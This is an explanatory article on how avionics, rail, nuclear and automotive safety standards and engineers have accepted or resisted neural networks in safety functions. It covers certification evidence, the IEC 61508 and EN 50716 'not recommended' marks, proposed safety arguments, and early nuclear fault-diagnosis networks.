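# How avionics, rail, nuclear and automotive safety engineers came to accept or resist machine learning

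## What safety engineers must show, and why a trained network makes it hard

Lives depend on electronics in aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and cars, such as the computer that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, the logic that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, and the circuit that shuts down a reactor. Before such a part enters service, engineers must show that it is safe enough for its job, and someone must accept their evidence. Since the early 1990s, developers have offered these engineers learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer.

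Some safety engineers have let learned components act on a vehicle, others have let them only advise an operator, and some standards committees have advised against using them for safety functions. Critics attribute the resistance to habit and slow committees, while many of the engineers say they need evidence that cannot be produced for a trained network. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of that evidence.

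### From a hazard to a grade

Functional safety is the discipline of ensuring that electronic and software functions do not cause harm when they fail or misbehave. The work starts with hazards and considers individual components only later. People who design, run and maintain a plant meet in a workshop to list what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. If a risk exceeds what the owner or the regulator will tolerate, they add a safety function and work out how dependable it must be. In *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) gives an example in which a dangerous condition arises once a year and the protection fails on no more than one demand in 200. An accident should then follow about once in 200 years.

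IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, groups such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. One failure in 200 demands falls within SIL 2. Functions that run continuously, including many in railway signalling, have a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead.

Aircraft engineers grade a function by the worst effect of its failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance circular on system safety, an applicant must show that such a condition is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it. Software that could cause it gets design assurance level (DAL) A, and software with no effect on safety gets level E.

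Carmakers work from ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. They rate how severe the harm from a failure would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (exposure), and whether the driver could still avoid the harm (controllability). A table turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the failure of both rear lights as an ASIL A case. It also notes that drivers can help less as automation increases, so automation can raise a function's ASIL. Nuclear engineers use categories of importance to safety instead of SILs.

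| Strictest grade | Field | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4, continuous operation | General industry, rail | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour |
| DAL A | Aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, for the catastrophic condition |
| ASIL D | Cars | 10⁻⁸ per hour or less, for random hardware faults |

A unit with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would fail about once in 114,000 years, according to Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (2023). Such rates suit parts that wear out or break. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020), which gives the ASIL D limit as ten failures in a billion hours, notes that the calculation leaves out systematic faults, meaning mistakes in design or development. All software faults are systematic. A programming mistake is present from the start and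 takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures.

For software, the grade mostly determines how much work the developer must do. According to the FAA, exhaustive tests can characterise a simple system, but a complex one has too many states, so applicants rely on development assurance, which consists of planned checks on requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Nobody demonstrates a billionth per hour for ordinary flight software by testing it, and this is relevant when someone demands that figure of a neural network.

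In many industries, developers gather the results into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that this approach works only if the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

### One requirement, followed down to a test

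Lundteigen takes a requirement for a process plant, "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure", and refines it. A reading from pressure transmitter PT-101 arrives through an input card, a safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output card drives valve XV-101. Suppose that the limit is 80 bar and that closing the valve trips the reactor. The code might then look like this:

```
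# REQ_123: trip the reactor on high pressure
if pressure_PT101 > 80.0:
    close_valve_XV101()
```

The first line is the trace. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical trace as just a comment like this one, which an engineer adds by hand after looking up the requirement. Writing traces is useful because it exposes gaps. If the engineer can find no requirement for a piece of code, the code may be unnecessary or may do something nobody wanted. Someone has probably forgotten any requirement that has no code. Traceability is the ability to follow these links in both directions, through every layer. Between the broad requirement and the code there is normally a layer of low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them without further information.

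A tester now feeds in 79 bar and checks that the valve stays open, feeds in 81 bar and checks that it closes, and files both results under REQ_123. Coverage measures how much of the requirements and code such tests have exercised. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers first check that every requirement has tests, then check which parts of the code those tests never reached. Suppose a technician added a branch to disable the trip during commissioning and forgot to remove it. No test written from the requirements would enter that branch, so the coverage report would show it as unvisited.

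### The same job done by a network

A small neural network could do this job too. Let it receive the pressure *p* and also the temperature *T*, since the plant's records contain both. It computes three intermediate values and adds them up:

```
h1 = max(0, a1*p + b1*T + c1)      (h2 and h3 likewise)
s  = v1*h1 + v2*h2 + v3*h3 + d     (trip if s > 0)
```

The thirteen constants are the network's weights (strictly, weights and biases). A training algorithm sets them, not an engineer. Engineers collect examples of plant conditions, label each one "trip" or "do not trip", and run the algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the constants to reduce a measure of error called the loss function. They then test the network on examples they held back.

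The requirement at the top and the executable code at the bottom are still there, but the low-level requirements between them are gone. None of the thirteen constants is the number 80, and an engineer has no grounds for writing REQ_123 above any one of them. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that when designers use a learned component, "those links are broken". The low-level tests disappear along with the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl add that no one can expect the remaining tests to pass at 100 per cent, because people use networks for functions that do not allow perfect answers.

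Structural coverage is in a way a worse problem, because the network can pass the check and still be dangerous. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a finding that a single random input exercised all of a network's code. The program multiplies, adds and compares in the same order whatever the input, and its behaviour depends on the constants. If some unusual combination of pressure and temperature pushed the score below zero and the reactor failed to trip, the fault would be as dangerous as the forgotten branch, but the coverage report would not show it.

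The developer could treat the weights as data and test them as such. DO-178C has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which Dmitriev and colleagues judge practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for a large network.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose using the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings as a substitute for the missing layer. An image of a street would trace to an entry such as "roundabout" in a model of the conditions the network must handle, and that entry would trace to the requirement. This gives a reason for including each item of data. For the step from data to weights, however, the method only records which dataset produced which network, and doesn't explain why the weights meet the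 requirement.

The toy example is unfair to networks. It has only thirteen constants and two inputs, so an engineer could map where the score changes sign, and nobody would train a network for a task that one comparison can do. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that if engineers could break a requirement into low-level ones, they could program the function themselves; they turn to networks for tasks such as recognising objects in images, where decades of trying to do that gave poorer results. The missing layer of low-level requirements is therefore partly due to the task, and banning networks would not supply it.

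How much the gap matters also depends on the grade. At DAL D, one step above "no safety effect", DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network could meet all the remaining objectives. At DAL C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a study of a network for reading airport signs, met some of them by testing the trained network, but found it practically infeasible to directly identify the requirements that the design had introduced.

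Besides the lack of traceability, the National Academies list several other problems. A network's outputs are always approximate, its developers struggle to say what region of inputs the training data covers, and the network has difficulty recognising an input unlike anything in training. Small deliberate changes to an image can also produce gross errors, and in one well-known case such a change made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. The report also compares a 5 per cent error rate, excellent on a standard image test, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because the first figure counts mistakes per image and the second counts dangerous failures per hour, and many mistakes on single images do no harm. Still, a camera network that is wrong on 1 per cent of frames, at ten frames a second, makes 360 mistakes an hour, and something else in the system has to make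 them harmless.

All of this concerns a frozen network, whose weights engineers fix before use. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that such a network is ordinarily deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It is unpredictable on inputs that no one has tried. Developers may collect data in service and train a better version, but under the FAA's approach each new version goes through assurance again. Online learning, in which the weights change during operation, poses a different problem, because evidence gathered before delivery describes a component that has since changed. The FAA calls the two kinds "learned" and "learning" AI. It treats learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

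### Who decides, and who writes the rules

An aircraft maker cannot sell a design until an authority such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies it. A nuclear operator needs a licence from a national regulator. In railway signalling, an independent assessor typically reviews the supplier's safety case before the railway or a national authority accepts the system. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. According to a comparison of safety standards for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, they must declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, which consist mainly of performance tests, but the ISO 26262 safety standard is voluntary. An earlier National Academies report lists litigation, warranty claims and damage to the brand as other reasons for carmakers to be careful. But they don't have to persuade an official before a car goes on sale, which changes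 what a safety engineer can achieve by objecting.

Regulators leave much of the technical detail to consensus standards. Manufacturers, suppliers, certifiers and public bodies send experts to a committee, which drafts the standard and answers comments. At the international bodies ISO and IEC, national members then vote on the draft, which needs two-thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so a determined minority can delay a clause for a long time. Following the standard may be only one of several ways to meet the legal requirements. The NHTSA comparison, for example, describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of satisfying the FAA, but not the only one.

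Revising a standard involves the same steps and is slow. IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, and its 2010 edition was still current in July 2026. A working group told the FAA in 1998 that existing techniques might not be enough for highly integrated electronics, a second group made recommendations in 2010, and the resulting circular came out in 2024. Neural networks had nothing to do with that delay, so a late rule on learned components is, by itself, weak evidence of hostility to them.

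### Three explanations of resistance

An objection to a learned component is technical if it names a property the component lacks and the engineer raising it would withdraw it once someone showed that the component had that property. For example, "Nobody can connect these weights to a requirement" is a technical objection if the engineer would accept a working connection. If the engineer responds to every demonstration with a new demand, the missing property was probably not the real reason for the objection.

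Professional culture means the habits, training and shared judgements a group of engineers uses to decide what counts as good evidence. The National Academies found that machine-learning and safety engineers differ in methods, standards and cultures. A difference in culture does not prove that culture decided anything, so each objection needs to be tested. An objection counts as cultural here if engineers raise it against learned components but not against equally opaque conventional ones, such as a bought-in processor whose inner design the customer cannot inspect. The DO-178C rule about configuration files is evidence that the engineers' objection is not cultural, since the rule applies the same demand to conventional data.

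Standards inertia keeps a rule in place when its stated reason no longer applies or when no one ever argued for it. The second case is hard to establish because committees publish their rules but seldom their debates. It is therefore hard to tell whether anyone argued for the "not recommended" mark that some standards give artificial intelligence.

An older dispute shows how the tests work. Lundteigen recounts that until the 1980s, simple electromechanical relays carried out the logic of industrial safety systems. When programmable controllers arrived, many automation and safety professionals doubted that they could use them for safety. They said that software faults could stay hidden for years, that people could alter software too easily, and that no accepted method existed for developing it. These objections were technical, and the last mostly stopped applying as methods matured and IEC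 61508 gave developers a common procedure. The professionals also said that they knew relays better. This objection was partly technical too, because relay logic was easier to understand and verify, although it sounds cultural.

A decision can have several causes, and their mix can change over time. A committee may exclude a technique because nobody can yet verify it. Later members may keep the exclusion even after the technique can be verified, only because no one has proposed an amendment.

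## Why general and railway standards marked machine learning "not recommended"

Engineers who reject AI for safety functions often begin with one row of a table in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. The table lists techniques for designing a program's architecture, with a mark for each at every SIL. Lundteigen explains the scale. A developer must use a mandatory technique and must explain leaving out a highly recommended one, but may replace a recommended technique with an equivalent without giving reasons. A dash means the committee made no recommendation. "Not recommended" (NR) means the committee strongly advises against the technique, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice.

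The row is called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that it is marked NR (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Braband works for the signalling supplier Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe for the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland. At SIL 1, the committee neither recommended the technique nor advised against it, according to *AI at work* (2021).

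Strictly, a developer could still use AI and justify it, but many readers treat "not recommended" (NR) as a ban. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, and Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, write that it practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing for Australian railways, use the phrase "positively not recommended". An assessor would have to accept the developer's justification, and in 2020 Braband and Schäbe knew of no published, complete safety argument for any AI application. Developers had no accepted example to copy, so NR probably differed little from a ban in practice.

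### A row written for another kind of AI

Part 7 of IEC 61508 briefly describes each technique, and its description of AI, which Braband and Schäbe quote, is favourable. According to that description, AI-based systems can support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision "in a very efficient way", because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". For example, if a train controller's two speed sensors began to give different readings, such a system would apply written rules to work out which sensor had failed, then change the controller's behaviour so that the train could keep running.

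That description fits expert systems, which reason from written rules, but not neural networks, which have no rules derived from a specification. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) notes that engineers can verify most rule-based AI by standard methods but cannot verify machine learning that way. Railways had some experience with expert systems. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom, cites a 1991 expert system for interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting routes, as an example of a model that engineers and auditors can fully understand.

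Braband and Schäbe argue that the committee advised against the technique, even though engineers could check its rules, because a control system that corrects its own faults during operation becomes unpredictable. The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same marks, which supports their explanation. They also argue that the AI row does not apply to a network that performs the control function itself, because such a network is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. On that reading, the row does not apply to a network that detects obstacles on the track.

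The argument is a sound reading of the row, but it is of limited help to a developer. A second table in the same part of the standard names properties that AI may make harder to achieve. Sovrano and Masetti list correctness against the safety requirements, freedom from design faults, simplicity and understandability, predictable behaviour, and a design that people can verify and test. Lundteigen gives her own reasons why trained components have trouble with several of these. For instance, the training data contain the specification only implicitly, and nobody can review the result as they would ordinary code. Safety engineers want these properties from any safety software, so a network would need them even if the committee deleted the AI row.

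*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, lists complexity as one of the main objections to AI. It quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said that a designer can make software "so simple there are obviously no deficiencies", or so complicated that none of its deficiencies are obvious. The post also includes the argument that "Non-determinism is hard to accept for safety". This argument is weaker, because it does not apply to a frozen network, which is ordinarily deterministic. The engineer still thought that the benefits of AI might become so great that the guidance would have to change.

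### The railway committee's version

The 2011 edition of EN 50128, the European standard for software in railway control and protection systems, also had an entry for AI fault correction. Its description was favourable and much the same as the general standard's, but its marks were stricter. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), EN 50128 confined the technique to SIL 0, the grade below SIL 1, and advised against it at every higher level. The railway committee had therefore extended the NR mark down to SIL 1, where the general standard had only a dash.

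This probably made little difference to the functions that interest train makers most, because those functions have high safety integrity levels (SILs) anyway. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking and speed profile control are SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3.

The British rail industry had looked at neural networks well before the 2011 edition. *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, a research project from RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body, ended in 2003. It investigated the networks' strengths and weaknesses and suggested possible applications, and RSSB filed it under safety. People in the industry therefore knew about the technology while the rules still described AI as a way of correcting faults.

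In November 2023, EN 50128 was replaced by EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. The corresponding row is now called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The new name omits "fault correction", so a supplier can no longer use Braband and Schäbe's argument that the row is about something else. At the lowest grade, called basic integrity, the mark is a dash.

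Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report in 2026 that railways still use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Their examples include neural networks that help maintenance staff predict faults in point machines, which move the rails at junctions, and in track circuits, which detect trains. For an obstacle on the rails, they write, "lives are at stake, leaving no room for errors". They want wider use of AI, so their view probably does not come from hostility to it. They also compare the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy of typical models with SIL failure rates, a comparison as loose as the National Academies' one.

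### Four problems, and an obstacle on the track

The committee gives its fullest reasoning in an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, *Railway Applications*. The first reason is the loss of traceability, because engineers do not derive a trained model step by step from system requirements, as they do with ordinary software. The drafters add that the training data probably leave out some inputs the system could receive.

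The drafters leave open the possibility that a network could perform a safety function. They write that if the function has a safety integrity level (SIL), developers would need to meet the standard's requirements for the model's software and the training algorithm, which are both conventional programs. Developers would also need new techniques for the training process and its result. The drafters then list four challenges and say it is "not yet possible to be confident that they can be solved". A driverless train, for example, might have a forward camera and a network that must report anything on the track ahead.

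The network's developers must first show that their training data are complete and accurate enough. They can photograph people, cars and fallen trees on a track, but in thirty years of service a train may also meet a mattress in fog or a cow lying down at dusk. The drafters require only that the data make it sufficiently unlikely that the train will meet a situation the data do not represent. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that such data are hard to collect because of railway access, privacy and the rarity of the important events.

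Braband and Schäbe illustrate the problem with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics are the same for all four to at least two decimal places, yet one set follows a straight line, another follows a curve, and a single stray point distorts each of the other two. A developer who looked only at the overall score could not tell a good fit from a bad one.

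Developers can reduce the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may work. The German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) sets out how to do this for railways. For example, an operator could limit the obstacle detector to daylight and dry weather, and the system could hand over when it got dark. That would narrow the range of lighting in the data, but not the range of objects that may fall onto the line.

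The next problem is verification, the check that the software matches its specification. For an ordinary braking program, engineers can measure test coverage and use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for faults that the tests missed. The drafters hold that neither method works on trained software because its structure is not visible or analysable. That is fair for a large image network but too broad as a general claim, since an engineer could map the behaviour of the small reactor-trip network.

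Validation, the check that the software does the job people need, raises a different problem. Training is meant to make the network generalise to pictures that nobody specified, but it is hard for an assessor to tell what it has generalised from. If most of the pictures of people on the track came from one test line with a white fence, the network might learn to report the fence instead of the people. It would then do well on held-back pictures from the same line and fail elsewhere.

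Some tools colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer, which might expose the fence. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show an example in which the bogie, the wheeled frame under a carriage, is highlighted in a picture that a network had classified as a train. They warn that such explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. They write that, for now, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model simple enough to understand directly, but such a model is unlikely to recognise a person in a photograph.

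The last of the four combines adversarial attacks with missing causality. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce a school-bus-style attack, a small deliberate change to the image, on a network that classifies railway signals. Missing causality is the more general fault behind the attack. The network relies on correlations in its training data, whether or not they are causal.

Developers have made progress on part of this problem. They can build a network whose output score changes by at most *K* times the size of any change to its input. If *K* is 0.5 and the score for "obstacle" is 3 above the decision threshold, no change to the picture smaller than 6 can reverse the answer. This is a mathematical guarantee, and the train could slow down or call for help whenever the margin was too small. But the guarantee covers only small changes to one picture, and it holds even when the network's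 answer is wrong. A network that has missed an obstacle will therefore still miss it after small changes to the picture.

### What the 2026 amendment would change

The draft amendment deals mostly with tools. According to CENELEC's summary, it is meant to clear up misunderstandings about the AI provisions. Under the new text, the table containing the AI row applies to software that runs in the railway system, and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code or application data. Developers may therefore consider AI tools for drafting code, writing test cases from requirements, or comparing actual test results with expected ones.

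New guidance covers the risks of such tools. An online AI service may change from month to month, so a developer who needs to rebuild a program ten years later may not be able to reproduce the tool's output. The drafters suggest recording the versions of models and data, and keeping local copies where possible.

The draft amendment leaves the technical requirements and recommendations unchanged. According to its summary, CENELEC did not adopt "less restrictive provisions" because there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI. CENELEC sent the draft to its national members in April 2026, took comments until 26 June, and expects to publish the amendment in April 2027.

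If the amendment passes, engineers may use a language model to help write an interlocking's code, under the standard's existing rules for tools and for checking code, but they may not run a trained network inside the interlocking without a justification that no one has yet supplied. Engineers can trace, review and test a line of code whether a person or a language model wrote it, but they cannot do this with the weights of a large network. This distinction suggests that the committee's objection is technical and concerns missing evidence, not AI in general.

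### Attempts to make the safety argument anyway

Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology agrees that the methods behind AI differ greatly from those that safety standards recommend, but it does not think this should rule AI out. Its guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), advises developers to close the gap with other safety arguments. UK authorities want developers to demonstrate that a system is safe, and where no standard or code of practice exists, developers can argue from first principles.

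In one such argument, Braband and Schäbe propose treating a network's mistakes as random failures and giving them part of the failure budget that the SIL allows. Engineers treat mistakes in other software as systematic faults. Under this proposal, an assessor would examine the network as a complicated statistical model.

Their example is a classifier that uses a single number. Adapted to the railway, suppose that the detector computes a value *x* for each obstacle it meets, and that the train brakes if *x* is above a threshold *z*. If values for real obstacles follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the probability of missing one is

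```
P(miss) = Φ((z − m) / σ)
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m* = 10, *σ* = 1 and *z* = 5, the detector misses about 3 obstacles in 10 million. If the train meets an obstacle once in 100 hours and the detector makes one decision each time, dangerous failures occur at about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within SIL 4.

If the true standard deviation is 1.25, the detector misses about 3 obstacles in 100,000 and the function drops to SIL 2. A 25 per cent error in one estimated quantity has made the system about a hundred times more dangerous. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known, which a real developer would have to justify. Nobody knows the distribution for an image network, and the result depends on its extreme tail, where there are hardly any data.

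Braband and Schäbe also considered evidence from service. By their figures, a developer would need 3 million hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take about seven months to reach the SIL 1 total and 60 years to reach the SIL 4 total. If the developer retrained the network, it would be hard to count the old version's hours towards the total. They concluded that assessors would have to analyse the model itself.

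Another approach is to put conventional software around the network. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) applies this to trains. A formal model describes mathematically how the train may behave, and a safety shield blocks any command that would break the model's rules. In certified control, the main controller must give evidence for each action to a small checker, which engineers can verify separately.

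Such methods work best when a simple program can recognise a dangerous command. A shield can stop a train from exceeding a speed limit, but it cannot detect that the camera network has missed a person unless it has its own sensor, such as radar or laser ranging. Much of the safety argument then depends on that second sensor. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe no learned component that has taken over a safety-critical railway function.

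### A bridge from the AI committee, and Ladkin's objection

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence*, to try to give developers something more useful than a "not recommended" mark. An ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI prepared it with experts from the group responsible for IEC 61508. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and contains no requirements. TR 5469 states that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

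TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It classifies applications by usage level, which depends on how much the AI can influence the safety function, and by technology class, which depends on whether developers can show that the AI meets functional safety standards. If they cannot show this directly, they work through three stages (acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and generating outputs) and choose the properties they need to demonstrate at each stage.

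The drafters accept that a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet existing requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs. An obstacle detector has no such relationship, because no physical law defines what an obstacle looks like.

For AI that is harder to assure, the report describes safeguards such as a supervisor that compares the network's outputs with a safe range and then limits them or switches to a simpler backup. In *AI and Functional safety*, slides for an October 2024 talk, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) proposed adding a separate component that watches for changes in the data and another that retrains the network. They wanted a person as supervisor, to gain users' trust.

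Steimers and Bömer, two researchers at the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, criticised the classification before the report came out. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, published their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. Steimers and Bömer pointed out that the class of an AI technology depends only on compliance with present or future safety standards, not on the technology's own features, even though the report was written because those standards did not address AI. The usage levels also do not account for how dangerous the whole system is. They thought the later chapters, on the specific risks of AI and how to reduce them, were more useful.

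Ladkin has a different complaint. TR 5469 describes AI as a model combined with an algorithm. The model holds knowledge, and the algorithm consults it to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that other software can query. According to the report, the algorithm "does not play a functional safety role", although its correctness matters, and engineers can often handle the algorithm with the existing principles of IEC 61508.

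Ladkin tests this picture on adaptive control, in which a network adjusts a controller's commands, as in the NASA flight experiments that began in the 1990s. Here the controller takes the algorithm's place. It contains the network and outputs commands to the machinery rather than a prediction, and a wrong command may cause the vehicle to do harm. The part that TR 5469 treats as ordinary software is therefore, in this case, both the learned component and a main influence on safety. Ladkin concludes that the report will not adequately cover adaptive controllers.

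The objection is limited because prediction is only one example of an output in TR 5469, and Ladkin says he did not explore others. The obstacle detector also fits the report's description fairly well, because a frozen network describes the scene and conventional software decides whether to brake. The objection matters more for a network that directly controls the train's motors and brakes, and most of all if it keeps learning in service. The drafters themselves warn that continuous learning undermines verification, because the function gradually departs from the behaviour engineers tested.

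ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to contain requirements. Myklebust and colleagues described how TR 5469 could lead, through this specification, to a European standard that manufacturers could use to show compliance with EU law. In September 2026 Lefebvre Renard and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

Myklebust and colleagues also noted that large companies had taken over leadership of the committees from consultants. The convenor for TR 5469 came from NVIDIA, which makes chips for AI, and the two convenors for IEC 61508 came from Siemens and NVIDIA. These convenors probably had some interest in seeing machine learning succeed.

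### Did the reasons come before the prohibition?

The prohibition seems to have come before the railway committee's argument about machine learning's training data. The AI row in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was for a system that corrects faults, and its description concerns rules taken from specifications. The row may be older than that edition. Braband and Schäbe's copy of it cites clause C.3.12 for an explanation that is in C.3.9 of the 2010 edition, so they may have used an earlier edition with different numbering, though the mismatch could also be a slip. EN 50128 had the entry in 2011, more than a decade before the committee's argument appeared in EN 50716 and its amendment.

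That order does not make the reasons a pretext. The general ones, such as predictability and a design that people can test, were already in the 2010 standard and apply directly to neural networks. The railway committee also changed the name of the old row to include machine learning, so it had to consider what the mark now covered. The draft amendment lists four things that developers cannot yet show, and a developer who could show them would have answered the objection.

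CENELEC's stated reason for leaving the marks unchanged is less convincing. It is waiting for accepted standards on verifying AI, which depend partly on other committees, and those committees have been slow. Sovrano and Masetti predicted in 2022 that European AI law would lead to a harmonised or replacement version of IEC 61508 by 2024, yet the 2010 edition was still current in July 2026. Such delays could prolong a restriction that began for technical reasons. Once TS 22440 is available, the railway committee will have to find fault with its methods, relax the marks, or explain why it has done neither.

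## Nuclear instrumentation: networks that advise but do not protect

The railway committee set out its caution in a table of techniques, while nuclear engineers have mostly judged a learned component by its function. It may inform reactor operators but may not shut down a reactor.

A reactor's protection system shuts it down when a measurement such as pressure or coolant temperature crosses a fixed limit, called a setpoint. The system inserts the control rods and may start emergency cooling. Several redundant instruments usually take each measurement, and their channels vote, so one broken instrument should neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the protection system to act automatically when it senses accident conditions, so a computer that advises the operator plays no part in the first response.

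### Seven accidents on a simulator

When a nuclear plant develops a fault, operators have to work out what has gone wrong, often under stress and from hundreds of instruments. Around 1990, Uhrig, of the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *Use of Neural Networks in the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* that each kind of fault changes the readings in its own pattern, which a neural network could recognise quickly.

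Real plants have very few recordings of serious accidents, so Uhrig's group took its data from the training simulator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The group cut the network's inputs from 80 plant variables to 27. The network had to tell apart seven accidents: a loss of coolant from the hot or the cold side of the reactor's cooling loop, a break in a main steam or feedwater line, a total loss of outside power, the ejection of a control rod, and a leaking steam generator tube. It identified all seven within two minutes, even when the group added noise to the signals.

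Only two of the seven diagnoses came before the simulated plant shut down. Late diagnoses were still consistent with Uhrig's aim of helping operators after a fault, but they show how different the task was from protection.

Other groups reported similar success. *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network* (Bartlett and Uhrig, 1992) adds normal operation to the same list of accidents. *Development of nuclear power plant diagnosis technique using neural networks* (Horiguchi, Fukawa and Nishimura, 1991) describes a network built at Toshiba to identify failed equipment, with 49 inputs, 20 hidden units and 100 outputs.

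Uhrig's colleagues also used networks to check sensors. A network estimated one instrument's reading from those of other instruments, and a large gap between the estimate and the actual reading suggested that the instrument was faulty. They tested this on data from an experimental reactor in Idaho and from a commercial plant. Training data is easier to get for this task than for accident diagnosis, because the network can learn from normal operation, which plants record in quantity.

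### A fault that was not on the list

*Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis* (Reifman, 1997) reviewed 34 publications from this period. Most of the systems matched plant readings to a list of faults that the developers had chosen in advance. They coped well with noise of about 10 per cent, but when a fault was not on the list, a network could still pick a listed one with high confidence.

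Suppose a network has learned to distinguish two accidents by pressure and temperature. Training has placed a boundary between the two groups of examples, and the network's score rises with distance from it. A new fault may produce readings that resemble neither group but lie far from the boundary. The network then gives one of the two known accidents a very high score.

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig wanted a classifier that would return "don't know" for an unfamiliar event (*Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, 1994). The most popular type of network could not do this, they argued, because it has no measure of how close a new case is to its training data.

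The following year Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) demonstrated a different type, the probabilistic neural network, on simulator data for the San Onofre 1 reactor in California. In such a network each training example typically adds to the score for its class, and it adds less the farther it is from the new case. If the contribution at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/2), for instance, an example at distance 1 contributes 0.61 and one at distance 5 contributes about 0.000004. If every class scores near zero, the network can withhold a diagnosis. The nearest examples also give the operator a reason for the diagnosis.

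Researchers at Iowa State University addressed the same problem by predicting the error in a network's diagnosis. According to *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using artificial neural networks*, their network diagnosed all ten disturbances in the study and gave a confidence level with each diagnosis.

These improvements helped but did not solve the problem. Distance is no help when a new fault looks like an old one. Reifman pointed out that two simultaneous faults may partly cancel each other's effect on the instruments, and that developers cannot list every combination. Adding a new accident generally meant changing the network and retraining it from scratch. Reifman found only one research effort on verification and validation in the nuclear field.

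### The 1993 meeting in Tel Aviv

In October 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a specialists' meeting in Tel Aviv on expert systems, and several of the papers were about neural networks. The meeting's report, *Current practices and future trends in expert system developments* (1994), predicted that regulators would approve expert systems, if at all, "outside of the control room and only on an advisory basis". The main concern was keeping expert systems independent of the plant's safety systems. Engineers would have to isolate them physically, and operators would have to confirm their advice before relying on it.

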